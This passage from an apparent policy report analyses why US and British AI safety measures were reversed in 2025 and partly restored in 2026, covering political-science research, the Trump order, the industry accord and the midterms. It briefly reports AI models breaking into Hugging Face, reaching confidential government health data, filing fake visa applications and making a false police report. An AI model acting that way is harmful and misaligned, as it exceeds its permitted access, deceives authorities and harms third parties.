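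The Affordable Care Act survived a repeal attempt in July 2017, but it has lost several provisions. Scheffler (2024) calls these the "ghosts" of the Act and notes that some disappeared with very little fuss. In December 2017, the same Congress that had failed to repeal the law reduced its penalty for going without insurance to zero. Congress had already repealed a long-term care programme in 2013, before it paid anyone, and in 2019 it repealed a tax on expensive employer health plans before anyone owed it. The penalty was supposed to lower premiums by keeping healthy people insured, but hardly anyone who benefited could have said how much they saved, while everyone who paid the penalty knew about it.

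Scheffler blames this partly on compromises that helped pass the law but made parts of it easier to undo. Congress later weakened even the protected parts. The budget law of July 2025, which ended many clean-energy credits, also imposed work requirements on most of the adults who had gained Medicaid, starting in 2027. The Congressional Budget Office expected the 2025 law to leave ten million more people uninsured by 2034.

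The health law survived the year it was most at risk of repeal with the support of barely half the public, while the far more popular net neutrality rules were repealed. The health law lasted because its supporters had more to lose and could more easily prove it to legislators. Its legal form also helped, since the attempt to repeal it took seven months of public votes in Congress, whereas the FCC needed only three commissioners to repeal the net neutrality rules.

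### An expert office with few defenders

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was closer to an AI safety institute. Congress created it by statute in 1972 to explain science and technology to its members. It produced about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. A board divided equally between the parties and between the chambers supervised it. By 1995 it cost about $22 million a year, a tiny share of Congress's spending on its own operations.

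Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink government, and Congress's own offices were an obvious place to start. Some Republicans also remembered the Office of Technology Assessment's doubts about Reagan's missile defence plans. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, led the office's defenders in the House, which voted in June 1995 to fund a smaller version with money from the Library of Congress. The Senate rejected a similar plan, and the final budget provided only enough money to shut the office down, which happened that September.

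OTA served committee chairs and their staff, and many of its admirers had just lost their positions along with the Democratic majority. Scientists regretted the closure, but most voters had never heard of the office. Bruce Bimber's history, *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), describes how OTA had survived for two decades by staying neutral between the parties. Its neutrality made it useful to both parties, but neither found it indispensable. If it had favored one party, it would have had stronger supporters, though probably stronger opponents as well.

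Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995 but never repealed the 1972 statute that created it, and later attempts to restore the funding failed. A law that makes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) permanent could also be left without money if the center's budget depends on an annual vote. Congress kept its other research agencies in 1995, so OTA's fate doesn't prove that such offices always fall. One of those agencies, the Congressional Research Service, answers questions from every member's office every day, so every member would have noticed its absence.

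### Reforms for everyone in general

OTA's problem was an extreme version of one that Patashnik studied in *Reforms at Risk* (2008). He asked what happens to reforms that help the general public a little and take a lot from an organised group. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes them as made without powerful interest groups behind them and often against politicians' own incentives. Kelman had run the 1990s overhaul of government purchasing, one of Patashnik's six cases, so he had a stake in the overhaul's reputation.

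The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks to pay for lower rates. Experts and both parties praised it, but the committees that wrote tax breaks kept their powers and lobbyists kept asking for them, so Congress spent the following years putting breaks back. By contrast, the 1978 deregulation of airlines lasted. Congress abolished the board that had set fares and routes, and airlines rebuilt their networks and bought aircraft for a competitive market. Within a few years, returning to regulation would have been expensive for the airlines themselves.

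Patashnik concluded that such reforms last when they break up the old institutions or lead people to make investments they would lose under repeal, and that popularity when they pass matters much less. Six cases are too few to establish how often this happens, and it is easy to judge an investment important only after the reform has survived. But the theory applies even if the beneficiaries are unorganised and don't know who they are. That makes it more useful for AI safety than the research on pensions, because nobody can identify the people saved when testing prevents a catastrophe.

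### How often majorities get their way

A policy without organised beneficiaries might still survive if governments generally followed public opinion. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips used national surveys to estimate opinion in each state and compared it with state law on 39 policies in areas such as abortion, policing and education. In a summary for Good Authority, they reported that policy was highly responsive to opinion but matched the majority only half the time.

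The two results are compatible. A state where 70% support a measure may be much more likely to adopt it than one where 50% do, even if many states wait until support is well above a majority. Since each policy was either in force or not, a coin toss would also have matched the majority about half the time. Matsusaka (2010) found that policy matched majority opinion 59% of the time on ten prominent issues across the 50 states. Matsusaka (2025) found that individual legislators' votes matched it 66% of the time.

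Lax and Phillips found that policy matched public opinion better on issues that received more attention. *Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues*, a study of seven prominent health and immigration policies, found that states were more likely to move towards the majority's position when the majority was large. Majorities for AI safety rules are very large, but in 2025 the subject was less prominent than those seven policies.

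In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific proposed change in national policy, and checked whether the change happened within four years. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only 43% of the time. Once they accounted for the views of affluent Americans and organised interest groups, the views of middle-income Americans had almost no independent effect.

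Other researchers dispute the second finding. Omar Bashir (2015) ran simulations suggesting that the method could badly underestimate the influence of average citizens. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. Gilens has answered that people who win only because richer people happen to agree with them have no power of their own. The data probably can't settle this, since it is hard to separate the influence of two groups that agree so often.

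Neither side disputes the 43% figure, which matters more for AI safety than their disagreement. Much of the shortfall arises because American institutions can block a change at many points. The same obstacles help supporters of a law already in force, as they helped the state AI laws in 2025.

### When a policy organises its opponents

Feedback can also work against a policy. Patashnik's later book, *Countermobilization* (2023), argues that backlash is a normal part of American policymaking. Policies provoke it by imposing losses, going further than people will accept, or threatening arrangements people are strongly attached to, according to New Books Network's *Eric M. Patashnik, "Countermobilization"*. The Affordable Care Act provoked backlash for years before its beneficiaries rallied to it. Patashnik's earlier essay, *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* (2022),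 points out that researchers developed feedback theory when the parties were less hostile to each other. New programmes then had time to settle in, which made supportive feedback look more typical than it now is.

A public campaign makes a policy's benefits visible, but it also alerts opponents to what they would lose and gives them a reason to organise. In *Limiting Policy Backlash*, Patashnik suggests ways to reduce this danger, including taxes that people hardly notice, though he doubts that anyone can neutralise opponents completely. The companies that would bear the losses from AI safety policies are few, rich and well informed. They will notice a reporting duty whether or not the public does, so keeping quiet would mostly leave potential supporters uninformed. Ben Horowitz offered money to candidates who opposed such rules even though no mass campaign had provoked him.

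### What the findings predict for AI policy

The studies were not designed for the measures of 2023 and 2024, but each has a fairly clear implication for them:

| Finding | Executive order | Institute set up by a minister | Summit communiqué |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents revoke distant predecessors' orders, especially with a friendly Congress (Thrower; *Between Two Fires*) | High risk after a change of party | High risk if a new minister dislikes it | Each new host can start again |
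| Programmes are most at risk in their first ten years (Berry, Burden and Howell) | Too new to be safe | Risk should fall with age | No programme to continue |
| People defend benefits they can see (Pierson; Campbell) | No defenders for reporting duties | Defended only by those who use its work | No defenders |
| General reforms last if they change institutions or attract investment (Patashnik, 2008) | Weak if companies only file reports | Stronger if others come to rely on its tests | Weak without a permanent body |
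| Majorities prevail more often on prominent issues (Lax and Phillips) | Little protection in 2025 | Little protection | Almost none, as voters can't tell whom to blame |
| Visible losses organise opponents (Patashnik) | A few rich companies have reason to fight | Little backlash while testing is voluntary | Little backlash |

Almost every theory in the table predicts the revocation of Biden's order, and the fading of the Bletchley agenda is just as easy to explain, so neither case helps much in deciding between the theories. The British institute is more informative because it grew, although most of the theories predict trouble for it. Patashnik's account of general reforms best explains this growth, since ministers had come to rely on the institute's tests. The American centre fits the same account, because officials kept the tests they used and stopped only the public reports.

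## The partial return of federal AI oversight in 2026

The officials who kept CAISI's tests but stopped its public reports were also building a new system of oversight. In June 2026 Trump, who had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, signed an order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models early. By early October, a testing framework, an accord with six companies and a new task force had followed. A change of party is the simplest explanation for the 2025 revocation, but it can't explain this partial return, because the same president was in office and his party still controlled both chambers of Congress.

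### Early access for the government

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, twelve days after calling off the signing of a nearly identical draft, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The decision depends only on how well a model can carry out cyber operations, which officials measure with classified tests. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days.

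Every step is optional, and one clause states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Trump still takes credit in the opening lines for removing Biden's constraints on developers. He had changed his position on looking at models before release, but not on regulation.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the May draft with the signed order. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30. This is better evidence of lobbying than anything available on the revocation of Biden's order, because the companies asked for a change to a specific provision, which then moved in their direction. The lobbying shortened the period but did not stop the order.

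### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary scheme. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that they had finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

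People who attended a meeting with more than ten companies on 4 August disclosed some of the contents. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the government would leave open-weight models out of this round of testing. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued together against early restrictions on such models, so the exemption suited them, though the article does not show that they asked for it. The exemption is odd because testing before release matters most for open-weight models, whose weights nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

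Companies had less freedom to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. In the same article, Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, calls the system "soft compliance" because a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Anthropic had just been in this position when the Commerce Department's June export controls led it to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Those controls amounted to a licensing regime, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and in some cases officials had to approve each partner.

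### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, covering areas such as cyber-security, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
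- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems are fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) found no formal means of enforcing it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies choose their own auditors, and because the accord sets no common method of testing, they will work out the standards at meetings with each other. Law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust problems. It adds that Illinois already required safety audits and that California had just passed a law on approving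 AI auditors. Some of what the companies had promised was therefore becoming compulsory under state law.

Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, alongside Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The Force has no statutory authority of its own, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

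Later in October the Force responded publicly to incidents Anthropic had disclosed. A model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website and sent a false report of a murder to the Philadelphia police, according to *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* from the Polish broadcaster RMF24. The Force said every AI developer must report such incidents immediately and repair the damage. It called this a national security duty but named no penalty and no way of checking compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

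On 17 October Clayton said that Americans wanted reassurance that the government was "the cop on the beat". But MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the Force was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory, so in October companies had a stern public instruction but no rule to enforce it. The officials with legal powers held them through their own agencies. Ferguson's FTC, for instance, had opened an investigation of several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expected it to compel testimony and documents.

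### What had come back

The 2026 measures replaced only part of section 4.2 of Biden's order:

| | Section 4.2 (2023) | June order and August framework | September accord | October demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any developer above a published computing threshold | Developers of closed models who volunteer | Six companies | All AI developers |
| Which risks | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons; loss of control | Cyber-attacks | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended access to systems | Incidents that have already happened |
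| What companies provide | Plans, security measures and test results, to the government | Access to the model, to the government | Audit reports, to their own boards | Notice of incidents and repairs |
| Legally binding | Yes | No | No | Officials say it is a duty |
| Penalty | Defense Production Act penalties for withholding information | None | None | None named |

*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes Biden's approach as voluntary too. That was true of the promises Biden obtained from companies in July 2023, but not of section 4.2 of his executive order, which required companies to tell the government about a training run in advance. That binding requirement had not returned by December 2026.

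The government had gained power in two respects since 2023. First, the June order let officials examine a model themselves, whereas section 4.2 of Biden's order had entitled them only to information about it. CAISI already had such access through its own agreements, but the new scheme brought in the NSA and the Treasury. Second, Biden's order gave officials no power to stop a release, while Commerce's use of export controls led to the removal of two models that Anthropic had already launched. The new oversight was also much less predictable, because companies could not read the NSA's thresholds as they could Biden's.

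All of this could disappear as quickly as Biden's order did, because it rested on an executive order, an unpublished document, a page of promises and a task force with a deadline. The accord says only that it "may make sense" to put its steps into law as the technology develops.

### Who changed the policy

Axios published the most detailed account of the change during the June dispute over Anthropic's models. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, worried that Anthropic's Mythos could harm the financial sector and raised this with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who did not usually deal with AI policy. She was receptive and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. Amazon also told Bessent about its concerns over the safety of Anthropic's models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter that imposed the export controls. Meanwhile, the advisers behind the earlier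 policy were leaving. David Sacks had stepped back from daily work, though he still helped delay the order in May, and Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June.

Axios relied on unnamed sources, some of whom clearly preferred Bessent to his rival Sean Cairncross, so its account may give Bessent too much credit. But the account fits the contents of the order. The test for models concerns only hacking, the Treasury has a leading role, and the planned uses of early access include protecting rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. An order written to calm general public unease about AI would probably have mentioned jobs or children.

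The summer's incidents came too late to explain the June order, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. They explain the autumn measures much better. The accord's promise that models will not hack systems in unintended ways describes almost exactly what had gone wrong, and the October demand responded to a specific disclosure by Anthropic. Pressure also came from Congress, where three House Democrats gave AI companies until 2 October to list every unauthorised intrusion by their models, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*. Their letter cited an OpenAI agent that had reached confidential data on an Australian government health portal in June.

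Warnings from employees probably mattered less. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to raise concerns in public, and the reversals of 2025 happened anyway. Later warnings may have had more influence because the incidents made them easier to believe.

Voters' anger over data centres and electricity bills was growing by the spring, but the administration addressed it separately from the June order. In March, AI companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which promises that data centres will not raise household bills, as Broadband Breakfast noted. Nothing in the June order would have lowered bills or stopped a data centre from being built.

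The approaching elections are the hardest cause to rule out. Wiles is a political strategist by trade, and her interest in AI could reflect worry about banks, votes, or both. Officials kept the August framework secret, which makes sense if they wanted to defend computer networks but very little sense if they wanted credit from voters. The accord, by contrast, had a public signing and almost no obligations, and Clayton gave his "cop on the beat" line to a television audience. A cautious reading is that security worries are enough to explain the June order, while public opinion may well have shaped the measures of September and October.

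### The money

The AI industry had begun preparing for the 2026 elections well before these events. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns), started in August 2025 to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI rules. It reported raising $125 million by the end of that year. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Ben Horowitz, who had promised such donations in December 2023. A rival network, Public First, backed candidates who wanted more regulation. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation co-founded it, and Anthropic gave millions of dollars to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

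The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to an analysis of campaign finance records by The Intercept, relayed in the newsletter HR NEWS (2026). About $21 million went to one Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent roughly $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent roughly $13.2 million for him. He lost in June by about four points to a candidate supported by the governor and Michael Bloomberg. The industry got the result it wanted, but Bores had used the attacks to present himself as its enemy, and some observers thought the attacks had helped him.

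After that, both networks pulled back. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. By late October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. The Intercept attributes the pullback to the industry seeing how unpopular data centres and AI had become. In a late exception, a linked super PAC spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

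The donors' retreat is some of the best evidence that public opinion on AI had gained political force. The donors still had money and strong reasons to spend it, but they apparently judged that open support from the AI industry would hurt a candidate. By October 2026, a rich opponent could less easily outweigh a large but passive majority.

### What the voters were voting about

Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In the NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Lau and colleagues concluded that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to act on AI policy.

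That conclusion depends on what the question covered, and reports of it differ. Lau and colleagues say it covered AI and data centres, Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) refers to "AI data centers". A voter who called a data centre planned near her home crucial to her vote has not asked for action on frontier models.

The answers are also weaker evidence of voters' priorities than they seem. In an October NBC poll, 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their area but still voted for Republicans.

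Reason, a libertarian magazine that likes data centres, still thought that they had shaped the election. Its writer argued that 3% was far more than in 2024, and that anger about electricity prices added to wider anger about the cost of living. He conceded that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than other Democrats. He suggested that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats less to attack. Candidates in difficult seats may also have been more willing to try the subject, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about whether the advertisements worked.

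Local ballots gave a clearer result, though only on data centres. Voters in ten states sided against the industry on all but one of 41 measures, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*; Reason counted two exceptions. Gardner (2026), in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, cautions that these wins give only part of the picture. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures, and they ranged from outright bans to advisory votes. Cato usually opposes new regulation, but the caution is sound, because the places that held these votes were probably the ones where people were already angriest.

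### Electricity bills and catastrophic risk

PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all campaigned for tough rules on data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on building them. Her opponent, Governor Greg Abbott, had frozen new grid connections in August after requests exceeded five times the grid's record peak demand. These politicians' demands concerned electricity, land and prices, and a governor can meet them all without learning anything about how OpenAI tests a model.

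The two concerns are connected in voters' minds, though. CBS found that most voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and that the people who expected this were also the ones who opposed data centres. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stood for people's fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as for rising energy prices. He did not list engineered diseases or models that escape human control. A moratorium could slow frontier development by making computing power scarcer, but companies could also build data centres in another state.

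A few candidates did run on AI regulation. Manny Rutinel, who had championed AI laws in Colorado's legislature and made them central to his campaign, won a seat in Congress. Bores, who had done the same in New York, lost his primary. Two races are too few to show how such campaigns usually end.

### After the vote

The June order, the accord and the October demand all came before the election, so its results cannot have caused them, but they may have affected what happened next. On 3 December officials met the six companies and announced dates for the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees would "aim" to meet by the end of January. Republicans had just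 lost both chambers, which gave the White House a reason to show progress, but the voluntary accord signed in September would have needed dates eventually.

Politicians may act on a perceived mandate even if the evidence for it is weak. Blair Levin, a former telecoms official, predicted before the vote that wins for Hinojosa and for Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, would convince everyone in politics that the revolt against AI was real. Both won. Within a month, more than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and Democrats were promising investigations of AI companies but had not agreed on who would run them. Lau and colleagues reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

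Passing a statute remained difficult. Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto any bill that passed. Overriding a veto would require about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, more than had ever broken with him over AI except in the Senate's 99-to-1 vote.

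## What advocates and strategists concluded from the reversals

Within a week of the Paris summit, more than a year before some federal oversight returned, supporters of AI safety policy began arguing about what had gone wrong. Their conclusions depended on which explanation of the reversals they accepted. Several also made predictions that can be roughly checked against the events of 2026.

### Three missing sources of leverage

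In February 2025, Leicht described three things that can make politicians act on a policy. Voters can demand it, a party can adopt it, or it can require so little and be so obscure that both parties let it through. He thought AI safety had none of the three.

Opponents of safety rules could appeal to things voters already cared about, such as growth, cutting bureaucracy and American supremacy, while safety had only shallow support in the polls. Leicht traced this to an early choice by the effective altruism movement to persuade elites, which had shaped its organisations, leaders and even its arguments. Democrats had not adopted the cause either. They had not campaigned on Biden's AI record and barely reacted when Vance disavowed safety in Paris. Passing measures with little public attention, an approach sometimes called "Secret Congress", works only when they carry little political risk,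 and by 2025 a Republican who backed AI safety risked seeming to help both Biden's agenda and China. Republicans therefore attacked the policies as Democratic ones, even though Democrats did not see them as theirs to defend.

This account attributes the reversals to both the missing constituency and the change of party. It fits the revocation of Biden's order well, but its main prediction has been less accurate. Leicht saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026 or 2028, yet by September 2026 they were "loudly demanding" new rules, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* The immediate causes were an Anthropic researcher's public warning that AI could kill everyone and the company's report of attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons, so electricity bills were not these Democrats' only concern. By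 then, however, the Democratic arm of the industry's largest campaign network had intervened in 15 of the party's primaries, and some candidates it backed may be less eager to pass a law.

Leicht also doubted that accidents would build support gradually, as they have for other causes, because AI "could go well up until it goes really badly". Anthropic's Mythos model and the attack on Hugging Face have since provided the kind of warning he thought advocates could not count on. They alarmed officials without causing a catastrophe, and the US government responded to both.

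### The warning against quick wins

Leicht advised advocates against taking whatever support was available. He warned them against pushing for strict enforcement of what was left of the old agreements, against another state bill like SB 1047, and against alliances with workers worried about their jobs or environmentalists fighting data centres.

Leicht reasoned that every ally brings unpopular causes of its own. If a sprawling state law put three start-ups out of business, opponents could blame "the safety movement" and use the headlines in the next fight. Advocates would then find it even harder to convince Republicans that their agenda had changed. He also thought the gains would be small, since a law in Texas was unlikely to determine how the most advanced AI turned out.

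Leicht's advice looked doubtful less than five months later, when an alliance much like the ones he had warned against helped defeat the ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. Safety groups such as Encode had helped build the alliance. Leicht partly changed his mind. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he called existing popular support "instrumental" in that victory, though he had previously treated it as little more than a number in the polls.

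Leicht still saw limits to alliances of this kind. In *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), he argued that writing a policy demands more of an alliance than stopping one. To stop the moratorium, Nashville musicians and people worried about human extinction only had to agree that they disliked it. A law on frontier models has to be precise, because even a slightly wrong one can do harm, for instance by encouraging companies to keep their most dangerous models for internal use.

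The reception of the Great American AI Act two months later gave this view some support. Its critics may have been right to reject the limits on state laws, but the alliance that had blocked the moratorium had no law of its own to propose in place of the draft.

Leicht was less convincing about renaming. He warned that calling the same proposals "AI security" would fool nobody, because officials would recognise the same people asking for the same things. But Kyle had renamed the British institute three days before the essay appeared, and it kept almost all of its work and grew. The cases differ, however, because Kyle was a minister renaming an office he already wanted, while Leicht was writing about advocates trying to persuade sceptical Republicans.

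### The case for building public support

Holly Elmore, who went on to run PauseAI US, a group that wants a halt to frontier AI development, had argued for public campaigning in 2023, when private briefings still seemed to be working. She thought advocates were neglecting the public and that campaigning would strengthen the work inside government. A senator is more likely to listen to a policy expert if constituents are calling about the same subject.

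Sceptics replied that the public already wanted AI development to slow down, so the effort would be better spent on policymakers or on softening the industry's opposition. Defenders of public campaigning answered that people can support a slowdown in a poll without voting on the issue. They also expected companies to keep attacking any law that passed, so supporters would have to stay organised after a victory. This view assumes that the measures of 2023 and 2024 fell because nobody outside government would punish their removal, and it implies that future measures won in private will be just as easy to lose.

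ControlAI campaigns publicly and also approaches legislators directly. In Britain, it has briefed more than 140 lawmakers, and over a hundred parliamentarians from several parties have publicly backed its call for safety measures. It aims to persuade enough of them, and build enough public pressure, that the government has to act. Because British ministers come from Parliament, some of the people it briefs may also become ministers. ControlAI believes that most politicians have never heard a clear account of catastrophic risk, whereas Leicht thought that by 2025 they knew a good deal about AI and believed they knew even more.

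Kyle's conduct suggests that information alone isn't enough. He said publicly that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic, but his government still put off its AI bill. ControlAI would presumably answer that he faced too little pressure. By late 2026 the group had a parliamentary bill to campaign on, but the bill didn't have the government's support.

#### Would a movement stay on the subject?

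Leicht's September essay contains the most detailed argument against a mass movement. He argued that such a movement would have to change its demands as the technology changed, which large movements find difficult. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would have been useless within a few years. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk from AI. He expected supporters to shift to easier, related causes, such as hostility to big technology companies, and politicians to satisfy them with rules that did little for safety.

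He cited the Brexit movement as one that won its single fixed demand and then could not transfer its strength to another. Critics of the essay pointed out that much of the same coalition later regrouped around migration and the claim that elites had thwarted Brexit. Changing demands may therefore damage a populist movement less than he supposed, although the regrouping also supports his fear that the new demands would not be the ones its founders wanted.

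PauseAI has had trouble attracting a crowd for its own demand. Its largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The following month the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, published a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction came last with 14.

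Some campaigners conclude that they should start with harms people can already see and broaden the demand later. They cite Britain's Online Safety Act, which owes much to the campaign by the father of Molly Russell, a teenager who died after seeing harmful material on social media. The Act covers far more than the content she saw. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it, but Parliament refused, and the government has since extended it. AI safety would have been harder to remove if it had been part of a law with such defenders. But tests of AI models for biological weapons risks would be an addition to somebody else's campaign, unlike child safety, which was the Act's purpose from the start. Ministers could drop the tests without upsetting most of the campaign's supporters.

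*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* describes experiments in several countries that exposed people to competing political arguments about AI, automation and the economy. The arguments changed which policies people preferred, but made them less likely to take political action. This suggests that making people think about AI is not enough to make them act. It doesn't show that campaigns fail, because reading a few paragraphs in a survey is a poor substitute for months of organising by neighbours.

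#### Whose movement?

Leicht also worried that politicians would dismiss a manufactured movement. In his view, 5,000 activists matter to a senator mainly as a sign of what many more voters think. If the senator learns that a foundation paid to recruit them, they lose that value, and people who object to AI unprompted may lose credibility too. He said administration officials were already tracking which advocacy groups the major AI safety funders supported.

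The recruiting became public in April 2026, when The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described an event in Berkeley where people who made videos about romance novels and tech tips learned how to warn their audiences about rogue AI. Industry money cast further doubt on the movement's independence. According to The New Republic, Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation.

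Campaigners who had come to AI safety from outside the field found Leicht's position offensive as well as mistaken. They asked why a small group of specialists should decide who could speak about a risk to everyone's children. Leicht replied that he objected only to deliberately creating a movement, not to people organising themselves. The distinction is hard to apply because unions and environmental groups also pay organisers. Leicht instead favoured a range of narrow groups with real members, such as artists concerned about copyright or young people campaigning against AI-made sexual images.

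Both sides could cite the midterms. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, distinguishes the safety groups from "AI populists", whose two main political committees targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, note that one of those committees succeeded in all six of its races, but say that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear. They write for the Center for AI Safety, which wants more regulation, so their caution is somewhat more credible. Committees also choose which candidates to oppose, and since Democrats won both chambers that year, a good record may mostly reflect choosing vulnerable Republicans.

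The elections did not bear out Leicht's fear that publicity about recruiting would discredit ordinary opposition to AI. The industry's donors pulled back because that opposition seemed real. But the opposition was aimed mainly at data centres, as Leicht's argument about drift would predict. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, residents fighting a data centre and researchers worried about superhuman AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute among safety advocates themselves over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing their models or to help the most responsible developers stay ahead.

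### Patient work inside government

A founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, estimated in 2026 that private memos and letters to individual policymakers made up about 70% of its work. He thinks newcomers often treat a meeting as their only chance to deliver an urgent warning, and damage a relationship they will need later. He recommends helping officials with whatever they are working on that month. After enough useful notes, an official may start asking for advice on the subjects the adviser cares about most.

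CeSIA used this approach on the reporting framework for AI companies that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process. It worked to include questions about whistleblower protection and the level at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable. These are small additions to a voluntary questionnaire, but they were achievable at a time when advocates could not get a pause.

The case for inside work is strongest where a few officials make the decisions. The founder thinks two or three people in the French executive matter more for AI policy than the whole parliament, partly because the main legislation comes from the EU. Macron's control of the Paris summit is consistent with this view. The case for inside work depends on the reversals having happened because the decision-makers were replaced or wanted something else, and it implies that policy will change again when someone reaches the right official.

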